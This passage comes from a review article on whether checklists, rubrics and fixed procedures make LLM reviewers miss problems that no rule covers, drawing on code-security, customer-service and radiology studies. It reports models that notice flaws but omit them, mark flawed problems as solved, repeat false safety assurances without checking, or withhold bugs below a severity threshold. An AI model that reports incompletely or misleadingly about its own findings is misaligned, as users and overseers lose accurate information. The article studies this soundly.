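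Older and smaller models failed differently. Haiku 4.5 left 21 of the 30 flaws unexamined, and Sonnet 5 misjudged 14. Opus 4.8 noted eight flaws, misjudged six and left nine unexamined, so no single explanation covers even one model's failures.

Even strong models overlook some flaws, so poor reporting does not explain every omission. On a second set, of standard textbook-style problems, the seven models that were best at the harder problems missed 43 flaws and had not examined 25 of them. The two sets contained different types of flaw, so the difference in results between them may have little to do with difficulty.

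Yang and Wang later changed the reply form for four Claude models. They replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked the model to name the type of defect and give a reason. Opus 5 went from rejecting 12 of the 30 impossible problems to rejecting all of them, and Opus 4.8 went from nine to all 30. The new form probably made Opus 4.8 check the problems, as well as giving it a suitable way to report flaws it had already noticed, since it had not stated the flaw at all in 15 of its 23 earlier misses. But the new form also reduced the number of valid problems Opus 4.8 solved from 24 to 19.

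The results also vary a good deal between runs. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 impossible problems in three earlier runs, but only 12 when given the same prompt later. Yang and Wang can't tell whether the model behind the service had changed or its results simply vary that much.

These flaws, such as a contradictory gauge reading, are part of the question, so a model can't answer properly without dealing with them. The locked gates are an unlisted problem, and a model can check the sums in the school notice correctly without mentioning them. Unlisted problems are therefore probably easier to leave out, although neither study tested this.

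### When a note says the check is already done

The strongest evidence that models sometimes don't look for problems comes from security reviews. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had models judge whether C or C++ functions were vulnerable. The prompt included notes from static analysis software, which examines code without running it. The researchers falsified some of the notes, either to report a missing safety check as present (a false assurance) or to report an existing check as missing (a false alarm). They compared each kind of false note with true notes about the same operations in the same function.

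False assurances that code was safe reduced the share of vulnerable functions that models detected by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven model configurations, and sometimes they raised it. Deepseek-chat disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%. Models typically responded to an alarm by going to the line in question and finding the check, but they more often repeated an assurance as fact without looking further.

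When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to check every claim against the code in a separate step, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. They therefore describe the original problem as "a failure to look". On 300 new pairs of functions, giving the model the results of this check raised its detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model, qwen-plus, improved by only half as much, and that improvement could be due to chance.

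To refute a false alarm, the model has to find a check that exists, but to refute a false assurance, it has to establish that there isn't one. When Liu and Gao counted by whole function, deepseek-chat refuted every false alarm in 48 of 57 but every false assurance in only 36. Part of the difference may therefore arise because false assurances are harder to refute.

Ticking off a checklist item could affect a model in much the same way as a claim that the code is safe, though a checklist normally makes no such claim. A pilot experiment in the same paper suggests this. It used 30 pairs of functions, each with a vulnerable version and a repaired one, and counted a pair as correct only if deepseek-chat judged both versions correctly. The model got 10 pairs right without notes and 11 with them. When the same notes were presented as a checklist, it got only five or six right, because it called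 more functions safe after finishing the list. This was a small test of one model, and the difference could be partly luck. Still, it is a rare case where the same information produced worse results as a checklist, and the errors are consistent with the model no longer looking for problems once it finishes the list.

In the main experiment, however, true notes about operations far from the flaw changed accuracy by no more than one point, so directing the models' attention elsewhere did not noticeably harm the review. But that score combines vulnerable and repaired functions, so a gain on one could have cancelled out a loss on the other.

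### Too many rules at once

A long list might also overload a model. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on writing short texts that obeyed between one and twelve rules, such as avoiding a certain letter or using exactly three paragraphs. Computer programs checked every rule, which avoided errors by a model judge. With one rule, the models succeeded about 71% of the time. With eight, they obeyed any given rule 41% of the time and all eight only 5.7% of the time.

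Vasileva found that failures on different rules were nearly independent, except when the rules depended on the same feature, such as the number of sentences. The joint score therefore collapsed mainly because each rule added another chance to fail, rather than because particular rules interfered with each other. Asking the models to plan before writing did not help.

The 5.7% figure matters little for reviews, since a reviewer who finds seven of eight listed problems has still done something useful. The fall from 71% to 41% matters more, because it means the model followed each instruction less reliably as the list grew. But the model was following these rules while writing a text, and reliability fell most for rules that needed constant tracking, such as word counts. It fell much less for simple requirements, such as including a certain word. A model that checks a finished document can apply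 the rules one at a time, so it may not have the same difficulty.

If a checklist overloads a model, the model should miss listed problems as well as unlisted ones, whereas a model that sticks closely to its instructions should miss mainly the unlisted ones. When Asgari and colleagues increased the number of checks from three to ten, judges caught about as many bad answers as before but wrongly failed many more good ones. That doesn't look like overload, though much longer lists could cause it.

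### Finding one target and missing the next

A model may also report a listed problem and then stop searching for others. This would resemble satisfaction of search, in which people find one abnormality and miss another. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, tested a simple version of this by asking two models to count the black Ts in 300 images full of black Ls. Each image had one to four Ts.

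Claude Opus 4.8 gave the exact number of Ts in 96.7% of the images and GPT-5.5 in 99.3%. Neither tended to undercount when there were more Ts or more letters overall. Instead, they wrote more reasoning, with GPT-5.5 using over a thousand tokens (short pieces of text) per image on the most crowded displays. By contrast, the people who searched forest photographs for faces gave up sooner after finding an easy one.

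Wick collected no human data for this task, so the human side of the comparison is a prediction from earlier research. All the Ts looked alike, whereas satisfaction of search usually means missing a harder target after finding an easy one. The question also named the target and asked for the total, which made every T a listed problem. The result is good evidence that these models can continue searching after a first success when the request clearly requires it, but it doesn't show whether they would mention a stray Q that nobody asked about.

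### What written reasoning can prove

If a model's reasoning correctly describes the clash between the coach and the gates, the model detected the problem before writing the answer, even if the answer leaves it out. The flaws that GPT-4o mentioned only in its reasoning, and the ones that newer Claude models noted before reporting "solved", are therefore stronger evidence of detection than flaws a model reports only under a new prompt. They still don't show why the model left the flaw out or gave the wrong status. It might have been complying with the user, respecting the scope of the request or filling in a form that had no better option.

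If a model's reasoning doesn't mention a problem, that is only weak evidence that the model missed it. In another of Wick's tasks, Opus 4.8 had to say whether an image contained a single black T among black Ls. It used three or four tokens per image and got every one right, so it must have processed the letters in some way without writing about them. Likewise, when Yang and Wang's coders classed a reply as unexamined, the model may have noticed the flaw without mentioning it. The amount of reasoning is no better a guide, because it depends on a model's training and settings as well as on the difficulty of the task.

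Citing earlier research, Liu and Gao note that a model's written reasoning may not accurately describe how it reached its answer. Asking for that reasoning can also change the behaviour under study. GPT-4o's answers addressed hidden flaws only half as often when it had to write a separate reasoning section. o3 reasoned privately before writing the requested section, and the researchers did not score that private reasoning.

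A better test for checklists would be to save the model's reasoning during a restricted review and have a second model, which can't see the document, list every problem the reasoning mentions. If a problem is on that list but not in the final answer, the first model noticed it and left it out. For the remaining omissions, researchers would need to examine the model's internal activity, which is possible with openly available models. None of these studies used either method with a checklist.

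## What happens in deployed review systems and audits

Companies use models to review customer conversations, software changes and security-critical code, often with a rubric or a set of rules. Their records show which problems these lists leave out. But none of these companies has published a comparison of the unlisted problems that the same model reports with and without its list. Without that comparison, a missed problem could have any of several causes, and the best available evidence of the cause is often the stage of the system where the problem was lost.

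### Fifteen kinds of fault without a category

The agent in *Catching One in Five* takes food orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Simulated customers wrote to it in English or Mandarin, usually sending five to nine messages. A model judge then gave each conversation a pass or fail in three categories: intent, brand voice and personalisation. The judge could also describe a suspected bug in a free-text note.

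People who read the transcripts confirmed 30 recurring fault patterns, 15 of which had no category in the rubric. In eight of those 15, the agent lost track of something, such as what was in the cart. Three involved safeguards, such as requiring the customer to confirm an order, two involved recovering when a conversation went off course, and two involved safety. In one conversation, the customer asked what was in the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy, and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. A careful agent would check the cart for dairy first, but the judge had no suitable category for an agent that didn't.

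In 220 conversations, the judge wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs. A keyword search classed 114 of these as describing faults in the confirmation step or the cart, and the judge had filed 113 of those under "brand voice". The judge still mentioned these problems, but the rubric led it to file them where someone looking for ordering faults would be unlikely to find them. The notes field worked rather like the extra clause in a "checklist plus" prompt. The rubric may still have caused the judge to overlook other problems, but the researchers never ran the judge without one.

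The paper reports a recall of 0% for the release gate, an automatic check that can block the agent's release. People confirmed 23 defects in a batch of 100 conversations, and the gate flagged none of the conversations. This result doesn't measure narrowing, because the gate wasn't connected to the rubric and would have given the same result even if a judge had noticed every defect and filed each one correctly. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded test. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, it reported 121 failures, all because the agent had not responded.

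Connecting the notes to the gate might not work well either, because many of the notes could be false alarms. The judge wrote a note on 57% of the conversations. When two people independently read a sample of 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 (19%) and the other in nine (11%). The samples may differ, and people miss things too. The researchers didn't measure how often the judge wrote a note on a conversation with nothing wrong in it.

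Besides the rubric, another plausible reason for the missed faults is that the judge scored replies individually, while many faults appear only when the reader compares messages several turns apart. The researchers suggest adding the four missing categories and judging a batch again. They predict that this would fix the labels but catch few of the missed faults that span several messages. Nobody has published that test, and measuring narrowing would also require a version of the judge with no categories.

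### Checklists from the Ethereum specification

The Ethereum blockchain runs on several independently written programs, called clients, which must all follow the same specification. If one client departs from it, the network can split. *SPECA* (Kamba and Sannai, 2026) describes a system that turns the specification into a checklist, links each item to the relevant code, and has a model check whether the code complies. When one client fails an item, the system looks for the same fault in the others.

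The team entered SPECA in a four-week security contest for an Ethereum upgrade called Fusaka, which covered eleven clients. The judges accepted 17 of its 54 submissions, or 31%, compared with 28% across the contest. Thirteen of the 17 came from taking a fault in one client and looking for it in others, which is an advantage of a reusable list. But 16 of the 17 accepted findings were "informational", the lowest grade, and the other was low severity. SPECA found none of the contest's five high-severity or two medium-severity issues.

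Kamba and Sannai trace four of these seven misses to details or unstated assumptions in the specification, such as which fields a program should use to look up a stored result. Two depended on timing, which is hard to judge without running the program, and one came from an outside software library. The first four look most like gaps in the checklist, and they think more detailed items would help. This doesn't show that the checklist made the model miss anything, because the team didn't give the same model the same code with an open prompt, and the model might have missed all seven issues that way too. Other contestants found them, but they differed from SPECA in many ways besides not having its checklist.

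A wrong assumption in the instructions also caused many false findings. SPECA's prompts treated messages from the part of Ethereum that executes transactions as untrusted, while the contest rules treated that part as trusted. Kamba and Sannai link 21 of the 37 rejected submissions to this kind of mismatch. The next version listed who could be trusted before checking any code. In a test after the contest, that version found three of the eleven issues rated low severity or above in six clients, including two of the three high-severity issues.

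*Beyond Code Reasoning* (Kamba, Murakami and Sannai, 2026) describes a later version that has the model try to prove that the code satisfies each of a set of precise statements, called properties. Using properties it generated itself, the system found eight of the contest's 15 high-, medium- and low-severity issues. It found all 15 after the team added seven properties by hand.

The system's design makes it likely to find what is on the list and miss what isn't, so this result is weaker evidence about the model than it looks. The system reports a problem when it can't prove a property, and it has no step for reporting a problem that no property covers. The six-question checklist for cloud security reports had the same limitation. The team also ran this test after the contest, when the answers were available, so whoever wrote the extra properties could have known which issues they needed to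 catch.

The list led the model to some problems that people had apparently missed. Kamba and colleagues report four bugs that developers later fixed and that none of the contest's judged findings had covered. They also had a practical reason to avoid a more open search, because 88% of the findings were false when they asked the model to "find bugs" in early experiments. With the property-based version, 44 of the 102 findings (43%) were false before filtering. But they don't report which real bugs the early version found, so the comparison doesn't show how many problems the list made the model miss.

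On another set of 15 software projects, they counted bugs that weren't in the existing answer key:

| Model | Extra bugs | False findings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12 | 6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 7 | 15 |

Kamba and colleagues think that more capable models stick more closely to the stated properties, while weaker ones drift into nearby code and sometimes find real bugs there. If so, narrowing could get worse as models improve. But DeepSeek R1 doesn't fit this explanation well, because it had the most false findings and the fewest extra bugs. Each model ran only once, and the team judged for itself that most of the extra bugs were real. Of the eight the team reported to the projects, outsiders confirmed two, and two turned out to be false alarms. Running the same models without the properties would be a much better test.

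### Security tools with fixed search procedures

A list can also limit which parts of a program a tool examines. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven tools on 265 known vulnerabilities in real software. Five used a language model within a fixed procedure. Two were general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which could choose their own searches. The other four were traditional analysers without a language model.

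Flexible searches sometimes found far more vulnerabilities than fixed ones. Codex, running GPT-5.4, found 66 of the 110 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs, while RepoAudit, a fixed-procedure tool running the same model, found two.

RepoAudit starts from a predefined set of operations and traces the code from there. To find a memory leak, it needs a list of the functions that reserve memory and those that release it. Its default set covers common functions, but large projects often have their own. One of the leaks in the study began with `nlmsg_new`, a Linux-specific function outside the default set, so RepoAudit did not start there.

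Li, Jiang and colleagues then gave four tools a correct list of each project's memory functions and changed no other settings. The table shows how many of 50 known memory leaks each tool found.

| Tool | Default setup | With the correct function list |
|---|---|---|
| RepoAudit | 0 | 24 |
| CodeQL (traditional analyser) | 3 | 28 |
| Codex | 34 | 45 |
| Claude Code | 40 | 48 |

This comparison is more convincing than most of the others here because it changed one thing at a time. The list helped every tool, including the two agents that could search for these functions themselves. But the list supplied facts about the project, such as which functions reserve memory, rather than kinds of problem to check for. It was also partly a hint, since a correct list must include the functions involved in the known leaks. A company that had to compile the list itself might see a smaller gain.

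RepoAudit still missed 26 leaks with the correct list, while Codex missed five. According to Li, Jiang and colleagues, most of RepoAudit's remaining misses happened because its fixed prompt produced code descriptions that were incomplete or that the next step couldn't read. Replacing older models with GPT-5.4 barely improved the recall of the fixed-procedure tools, so the procedures seem to have limited what the models could find. A lack of computing power probably doesn't explain the misses, since RepoAudit with GPT-5.4 cost an average of $85 per project on a separate set of software, compared with about $5 for Codex.

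A fixed procedure can do nearly as well as Codex. INFERROI, a tool designed to find one type of resource leak in Java programs, found 33 of 50, while Codex found 39. RepoAudit and Codex also differ in their prompts, search tools and ways of checking results, so the gap between them can't be attributed to flexibility alone. The researchers ran each setup only once.

Every tool in the study had particular types of vulnerability to find, and the researchers scored only those types, so the study doesn't measure narrowing. The results do show that limiting where a tool looks can make it miss even the listed problems.

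### Limiting where a reviewer looks

Limiting the search can also help, as GitHub's *Better tools made Copilot code review worse*, published in July 2026, seems to show. Copilot code review is a service that comments on possible problems in proposed changes to a program. GitHub replaced the service's search tools with those of a more general coding assistant and expected better reviews. In internal tests, the reviews instead cost more and contained fewer useful comments.

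Based on the logs, a likely reason was that the tools came with instructions suited to a general assistant, and the reviewer read widely through the code as if it had to understand the whole project. GitHub rewrote the instructions so that the reviewer would start from the changed lines, form a specific question, search for places that could answer it, and read only the relevant parts. For example, if a change affects a function that decides who may do something, the reviewer should look for code that relies on the function's old behaviour, without having to read every file that mentions the function.

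In production, the average review then cost about 20% less than in a control group, and GitHub says that quality held up.

These instructions limit where the reviewer looks but not what counts as a problem. Suppose the school has already sent out its notice and now changes only the coach's return time, from three o'clock to five. An instruction to start from the change and look for anything that depends on it should lead the model to check the caretaker's closing time and find that the gates will be locked, even though no rule mentions gates. It might not lead the model to the peanut butter sandwiches, but the change didn't cause that problem. A model told to "check the sums, and check that the dates agree" could read the whole notice without reporting either problem.

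Limiting where a reviewer looks can still make it miss unlisted problems when the evidence is elsewhere. GitHub's account doesn't rule this out, because it includes no quality figures, only the statement that the production data gave no reason to block the release. A small fall in recall could easily go unnoticed, especially since nobody knows all the bugs in the code customers submit.

GitHub had a control group but doesn't say exactly what the control used. If the control was the old reviewer, both the tools and the instructions were different, and each could account for part of the saving. The internal tests suggest that the instructions mattered, since the new tools made reviews worse without them. The same approach didn't bring a similar gain for the general assistant, perhaps because its users often have no single change for it to start from.

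Alibaba's code reviewer, described in *OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), uses fixed rules to choose which files to review and what to look for in each. A model then examines each file with a small set of search tools, and a separate step removes comments that the code change contradicts. On 200 real code changes, the system had an F1 score of 25.1%, against 11.6% for Claude Code with the same underlying model, and it used far less text. F1 combines precision and recall, so it can rise because a system makes fewer false complaints, even if it misses more real problems. OpenCodeReview also changed the rules, the search tools and the final filter together, so the result doesn't show the effect of the fixed criteria alone.

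### A rule-based reviewer next to an open one

The Japanese company GA technologies comes closer to making the missing comparison, though it didn't set out to. Its system, Kleene, reviews a programmer's change before colleagues see it. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues, 2026) describes how each review uses three kinds of model reviewer. One works from the code alone, another consults outside sources, and a third reads rules based on comments people made on earlier changes. If the rules narrow the third reviewer's search, the first can still report problems that the third misses.

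Kleene's method of creating rules shows why a company might want them. The system hides an old comment by a human reviewer and has a model review the same change up to three times. If the model never raises the same issue, the comment can be used to create a rule. The model missed the issue in 627 of 974 cases (64%). That isn't a fair estimate of what open-ended reviews miss in general, because the system had usually filtered the comments beforehand and developers ran the tests as part of their normal work. But many of these comments concern a team's own conventions, which a model is unlikely to know unless someone supplies them.

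During 65 days of use, 464 rules could have come up at least once. The rule-based reviewer cited 259 of them, 195 led to a comment that the system didn't withhold, and 94 led to a comment with a recorded code change. Some of the uncited rules may not have applied to anything. The records don't show which rules the reviewer opened, so we can't tell whether reading many irrelevant rules made it miss something else.

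Kleene also keeps the comments that its reviewers withhold, which lets the company tell when a reviewer noticed a problem but didn't report it. A reviewer must withhold a comment unless it can answer yes to three questions, including whether the problem could cause a fault or create work later, and whether the reasons would persuade the developer. The system withheld 5,590 of 13,287 possible comments, or 42%.

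Asada and colleagues used the records to track the rules, not to compare the reviewers. They don't report how often the reviewer without rules found a real problem that the rule-based one missed in the same change. Developers could judge a sample of comments from both, including the withheld ones, and count only the problems that no rule covers. A difference between the reviewers might still come from other parts of their instructions, or from changes to the underlying models, which the company didn't keep fixed. Running the rule-based reviewer again with an empty set of rules and the same model would avoid both difficulties.

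## Searching first and checking against rules afterwards

A team can first ask a model what is wrong without showing it any rules, and then check its findings against the rules. This is propose-then-verify, the last arm of the four-arm test. It should limit narrowing, because the rules can't influence the initial search. But nobody seems to have compared the full procedure with a checklist by counting the unlisted problems that each one reports, so the evidence comes from tests of its separate parts.

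### How the procedure works

For the school notice, the steps would be:

1. The model reads the notice under an open prompt, with no list, and reports everything it suspects, including problems it is unsure about.
2. It records each candidate with its evidence, such as the line about the sandwiches and the two names on the allergy list.
3. A second run, which can't see the reasoning of the first, checks each candidate against the notice and rejects those that the notice contradicts.
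4. The model reads the rules, labels the candidates that fall under one, and goes back to the notice for any rule that has no candidate yet.
5. It merges duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by how serious they are, and removes whatever the user has said they don't want to hear about.

Suppose the open search finds the wrong total, the sandwiches, the locked gates and a complaint that the notice gives no return time. In step 3 the model removes the complaint, because the notice gives the coach's return time as five. The search missed the clash between Tuesday and Wednesday, but the model finds it in step 4 when it goes back to apply the rule about dates. Anything new from step 4 needs the same check as the other candidates. The parents then hear about all four mistakes, including the two that no rule covers.

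Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026) describes a similar sequence for finding security vulnerabilities, based on work with security teams. Anthropic first had the same agents find and verify vulnerabilities, but the agents filtered out real ones that a separate verifier would have confirmed. It now recommends giving the verifier only the code and either the written finding or a working attack, because a verifier that reads the finder's reasoning may just agree with it.

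Anthropic also suggests telling the verifier to assume that every finding is false and to look for reasons why. Across the teams, this roughly halved the rate of findings that attackers couldn't exploit. Also requiring the verifier to build a working attack brought false positives close to zero. Anthropic doesn't report how many real vulnerabilities these verifiers rejected, and a strict verifier will probably reject some. A failed attack doesn't prove that a finding is false. Failing to confirm a problem in a contract or a school notice doesn't disprove it either, so if the verifier can neither confirm nor refute a candidate, the safer choice is to keep it and mark it as unproven.

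### A missing rule is no reason to delete a finding

Keeping only the candidates that match a rule makes the report short and tidy, but the school would then learn only about the total and the dates. A closed checklist would have given it the same result with a shorter search.

If the open search proposes a share *s* of the unlisted problems, and the later steps keep a share *k* of those, the recall of unlisted problems in the final report is

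*s* × *k*.

If *s* is 80% and *k* is 90%, 72% of the unlisted problems reach the user. A filter that requires a matching rule sets *k* to zero for all of these problems, however good the search was. Verification can't raise recall above *s*, because it can't restore a problem that the search never proposed.

Consulting the rules in step 4 gives the model a second chance to find listed problems, which is the reason to do it. If recall for these problems starts at the same 72%, and the pass through the rules finds and keeps 70% of those still missing, recall rises to about 92%.

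Rules can also remove findings legitimately, when they describe something the user accepts. One team in Anthropic's account had a false positive rate of 40%, even though its findings were reproducible and backed by working attacks. The developers rejected findings that didn't fit the project's threat model, a document that sets out which people and inputs the system trusts and which vulnerabilities matter. If a project trusts its configuration files, that is a good reason to drop a finding about someone tampering with them. But the lack of a rule about gates is not a good reason to drop a finding about gates, because it shows only that whoever wrote the rules didn't think of them.

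Besides filtering findings with the threat model at the end, Anthropic recommends using it during the search to choose which parts of the code to examine and to skip known non-issues. This may be unavoidable for a very large program, because scanning all of it would be impractical. But if the threat model omits something important, the search may never reach it, and filtering at the end can't recover it. Anthropic notes that a model that mistakes an internet-facing service for an internal one will report too few vulnerabilities.

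### What Anthropic's prompting guides advise

In the same post, Anthropic reports that more prescriptive prompts make discovery worse and that long checklists tend to lead to fewer novel bugs. It advises describing the goal and the system and leaving the method to the model, but also recommends naming a specific class of vulnerability when a team wants to focus on one. These observations come from people who have run many such searches, but Anthropic publishes no numbers, so readers can't tell how large the loss was or how long a checklist has to be to cause it.

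Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* advises separating finding problems from filtering them. If a review prompt tells the model to be conservative or to report only serious issues, Opus 4.8 may investigate the code just as thoroughly and identify the bugs, but leave out those it judges don't meet that standard. Precision usually rises and measured recall can fall, even though the model is better at finding bugs than its predecessors. The suggested prompt begins "Report every issue you find, including ones you are uncertain about", and asks for a confidence level and a severity with each finding so a later step can rank them.

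This would be a clear case of a model noticing a problem and not reporting it, but Anthropic says only that it might happen and publishes no measurements. The prompts also set a threshold rather than a list of topics. A model that follows "only report high-severity issues" literally may well follow "check the sums and the dates" literally too, but the guide doesn't establish that.

The advice still applies to at least one newer model. Anthropic again warns in its guide to Claude Opus 5 that a conservative review prompt can make the model report less. Its general guide, *Prompting best practices*, covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2 and advises users to retest any technique measured on one model before relying on it with another. Anthropic also recommends general instructions over prescriptive steps when a model is reasoning. The guide describes drafting, reviewing against criteria and revising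 as separate calls, so that developers can log each stage. These logs would show whether the model didn't find a missing problem or found it and then filtered it out.

A user who wants a single pass can still follow part of the advice. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic suggests stating the threshold for reporting concretely. A user might ask for any bug that could cause incorrect behaviour, a failed test or a misleading result, and exclude only style and naming issues. This tells the model which consequences matter without listing the kinds of bug that could cause them. For the school notice, the prompt could be "report anything that could leave a child unsafe, or a parent misinformed or out of pocket", which covers the peanuts and the gates without mentioning either.

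### Specialists with a general agent in reserve

Some systems include an open search but give it a smaller role. *LISA Technical Report* (Sun, Tan and Deng, 2025) describes a tool for auditing smart contracts. LISA has a library of vulnerability patterns from past audits and a set of specialised agents that each look for particular kinds of flaw. A scheduler compares new code with the library and sends each part to the specialists that seem relevant. If no specialist matches a part, a general agent examines it with broader but shallower methods.

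This reverses propose-then-verify by checking for known patterns first and leaving the rest to the open search. This order can miss an unfamiliar flaw in familiar-looking code, because that code goes to a specialist that is looking for something else. In the school notice, the line about the cost would go to a specialist in sums, and the general agent would never read it.

LISA does fairly well with findings that match no known pattern. It first checks every finding against the code, and discards or downgrades those that are factually wrong. A finding that survives but resembles nothing in the library gets a lower confidence score or goes to a person for review. This is better than deleting it, provided that someone reads the low-confidence findings. When discussing flaws that LISA missed, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that low confidence can lead to findings being "dropped or flagged for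 manual review", so a low score can have the same effect as a rule that deletes.

Their results don't show what the general agent contributes, since they never ran LISA without it. In an audit of one investment contract with twelve known flaws, LISA found four of the nine medium-severity flaws and none of the three high-severity ones. It was the only AI tool to find one of the four, which lets an attacker place transactions on either side of someone else's. The leading human auditor found all three high-severity flaws. Sun and colleagues suggest that the library may have lacked the patterns to recognise them, or that the agents couldn't reason deeply enough about what the developers had intended. The first explanation would suggest that the library narrowed the search only if the same model found the flaws in an open search. Every other AI tool in the comparison also missed two of the three,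 so those two may just have been hard to find.

### Specialists in parallel

Anthropic's Code Review is a paid service that comments on proposed changes to software. According to its documentation, several agents examine a change and the surrounding code at the same time, each looking for a different class of issue. A verification step then checks the candidate issues against how the code actually behaves, and the service removes duplicates and ranks the rest. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average.

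Dividing the work gives each kind of problem its own search, so finding one problem early needn't distract from the others. This doesn't guarantee an open search, because an unusual bug still has to fall within some agent's class to be found. The classes may be broad enough for that, since they include logic errors and subtle regressions (things that used to work and no longer do).

Customers can add their own rules in a file called REVIEW.md. The service departs from propose-then-verify here, because it gives the file to the agents that find problems as well as those that verify them. Customers can also name kinds of findings that the service should never post. Anthropic warns that a long file dilutes the most important rules, but its documentation gives no figures on how a long file affects the detection of problems that no rule covers. A customer could test this by reviewing the same changes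 with and without the file and counting the real bugs outside the rules found in each case.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that, in the company's own use, the share of code changes that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The second figure suggests high precision, although engineers may not mark every bad comment. Neither figure measures recall, and Anthropic doesn't compare the service with a single open review that costs the same. The post also describes one good unlisted find. While reviewing a change to encryption code at TrueNAS, the service found an older bug in neighbouring code that wiped stored encryption keys every time the system synchronised.

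Running an open search over all the material alongside the specialised passes is probably the safest option for coverage. GA technologies does this with the reviewer that works from the code alone. Running the open search every time takes more compute than using it only as a fallback, and it produces more candidates for the verifier to check.

### An open critic and its false alerts

An open search can also come second, as a check on an existing narrow report. Shin tested this with 24 of the radiology descriptions. GPT-4o mini wrote a report on the nodule for each description and left out the dangerous finding every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then received the report and the original description, with an instruction to flag any critical finding that the report had omitted. It flagged the missing finding in all 24 cases.

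To measure false alarms, Shin also gave this critic 24 matched descriptions with nothing dangerous in them beyond the nodule. It raised three false alerts, a specificity of 0.88. None invented an acute condition. One flagged the report's classification of the nodule and recommended follow-up, and the other two flagged missing statements that something was absent or stable.

The critic was a stronger model than the one that wrote the reports, and it had a second pass at the material. Sonnet also reported nearly every dangerous finding in these descriptions when given only an open prompt. So the experiment shows that asking a capable model the open question repairs a narrow report, but not that the critic needed the narrow report or that GPT-4o mini could have repaired its own work.

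False alerts matter more when dangerous findings are rare. Suppose a hospital runs the critic on 1,000 narrow reports, and 20 of the scans have a dangerous finding that the report omits. At the rates Shin measured, the outcome would be:

| | Dangerous finding omitted | Nothing dangerous omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 20 | 980 |
| Critic raises an alert | 20 | about 118 |
| Critic raises no alert | 0 | about 862 |

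Only 20 of the 138 alerts, or 14%, would be real. Doctors would dismiss about six false alerts for every dangerous finding they recovered. That effort is worthwhile if the finding is a collapsed lung, but if the critic's findings are mostly trivial, doctors may stop reading the alerts, including the real ones.

These numbers are also quite uncertain. With 24 cases of each kind, the data are compatible with a critic that catches as few as 86% of the omissions and raises anywhere from about 26 to 317 false alerts per 1,000 reports. The critic would also have more to miss and more to flag in real scans and long reports than in these short descriptions.

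### Separate verification of radiology reports

A hospital is better off if a verifier checks error alerts before a doctor sees them. Kim, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, using OpenAI's o3 to look for errors in 1,000 real radiology reports. They compared three versions of the system. In the first, one prompt asked o3 to find errors and rule out false alarms. In the second, a small, cheap model first cut each report down to its findings and conclusions, then o3 did both jobs in one prompt. The third kept the shortening step but had o3 list candidate errors in one call and re-examine them in another.

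| Version | Precision | Model cost per 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt for everything | 6.3% | $9.72 |
| Shortened report, then detection and verification together | 7.9% | $6.85 |
| Shortened report, then detection and verification apart | 15.9% | $5.57 |

A person had to check 192 reports with the first version but only 88 with the third. Each version found between 12 and 14 real errors, and the third found all 14 that any version found. Splitting the two jobs therefore removed false alarms without visibly reducing the number of real errors found.

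One report, for example, recorded no masses in the lower pelvis but, elsewhere, cancer that had spread to the pelvic bones. The first two versions flagged this as a contradiction, but the separate verifier correctly distinguished the sentence about the pelvic cavity from the one about the bones. Most of the remaining false alarms were subtler, such as flagging two phrases that a doctor would read as equivalent.

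Fourteen errors are too few to rule out a modest loss, though. Nobody checked the reports the system did not flag, so the recall of all three versions is unknown. Kim and colleagues also defined kinds of error, such as a wrong location or measurement, in advance and did not look separately at problems outside those categories.

By their estimates, doctors' time costs far more than computing. They put a radiologist's pay at about $4.74 a minute. At a minute per report, checking 192 reports costs about $910 and checking 88 costs about $417, while the model costs less than $10 in either case. At the same rate, the 138 alerts from Shin's critic would cost about $654 to check, or $33 for each dangerous finding recovered.

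### A fresh session for the second look

In the radiology system, every call to the model started a new session, so the verifier couldn't see the detector's reasoning. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether a fresh session helps. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, and five errors were added to each. The model then reviewed them in four ways.

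| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, finished text only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session, with the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, two reviews | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

One review in a new session did better than two reviews in the session that had produced the text, and the difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.004). One review in a new session did not reliably do better than one in the original session (p = 0.26). Song first reported that it did, but later found that the records of one run might not be genuine model output, excluded that run, and withdrew the claim.

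A difference in language complicates even the firmer result. The texts were in Korean, and the model reviewed them in Korean in the old session but in English in the new ones. The program that matched its findings to the planted errors may have favoured findings written in Korean. Song can't tell which way the difference biases the comparison.

The experiment provides little evidence about unlisted problems, because the reviewer in the new session worked from a five-item list covering facts, consistency, suitability for the setting, possible misreadings and completeness. Each text contained one planted error of each kind. The list therefore covered every planted error, at least in broad terms, but the model still missed nearly three quarters of them.

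Errors in the draft of Song's own paper illustrate why a pass for listed problems is useful. A fresh session reviewed the draft and found 15 errors, including numbers that didn't match between the summary and the tables. A later session focused on the references and found ten more, including seven entries with wrong or invented author names. The first, broader review had not questioned whether the authors were real. This is one anecdote, and the second reviewer was reading a corrected draft, but a rule such as "check that every reference exists" would have been an easy way to catch those errors in step 4.

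### The price of asking for every problem

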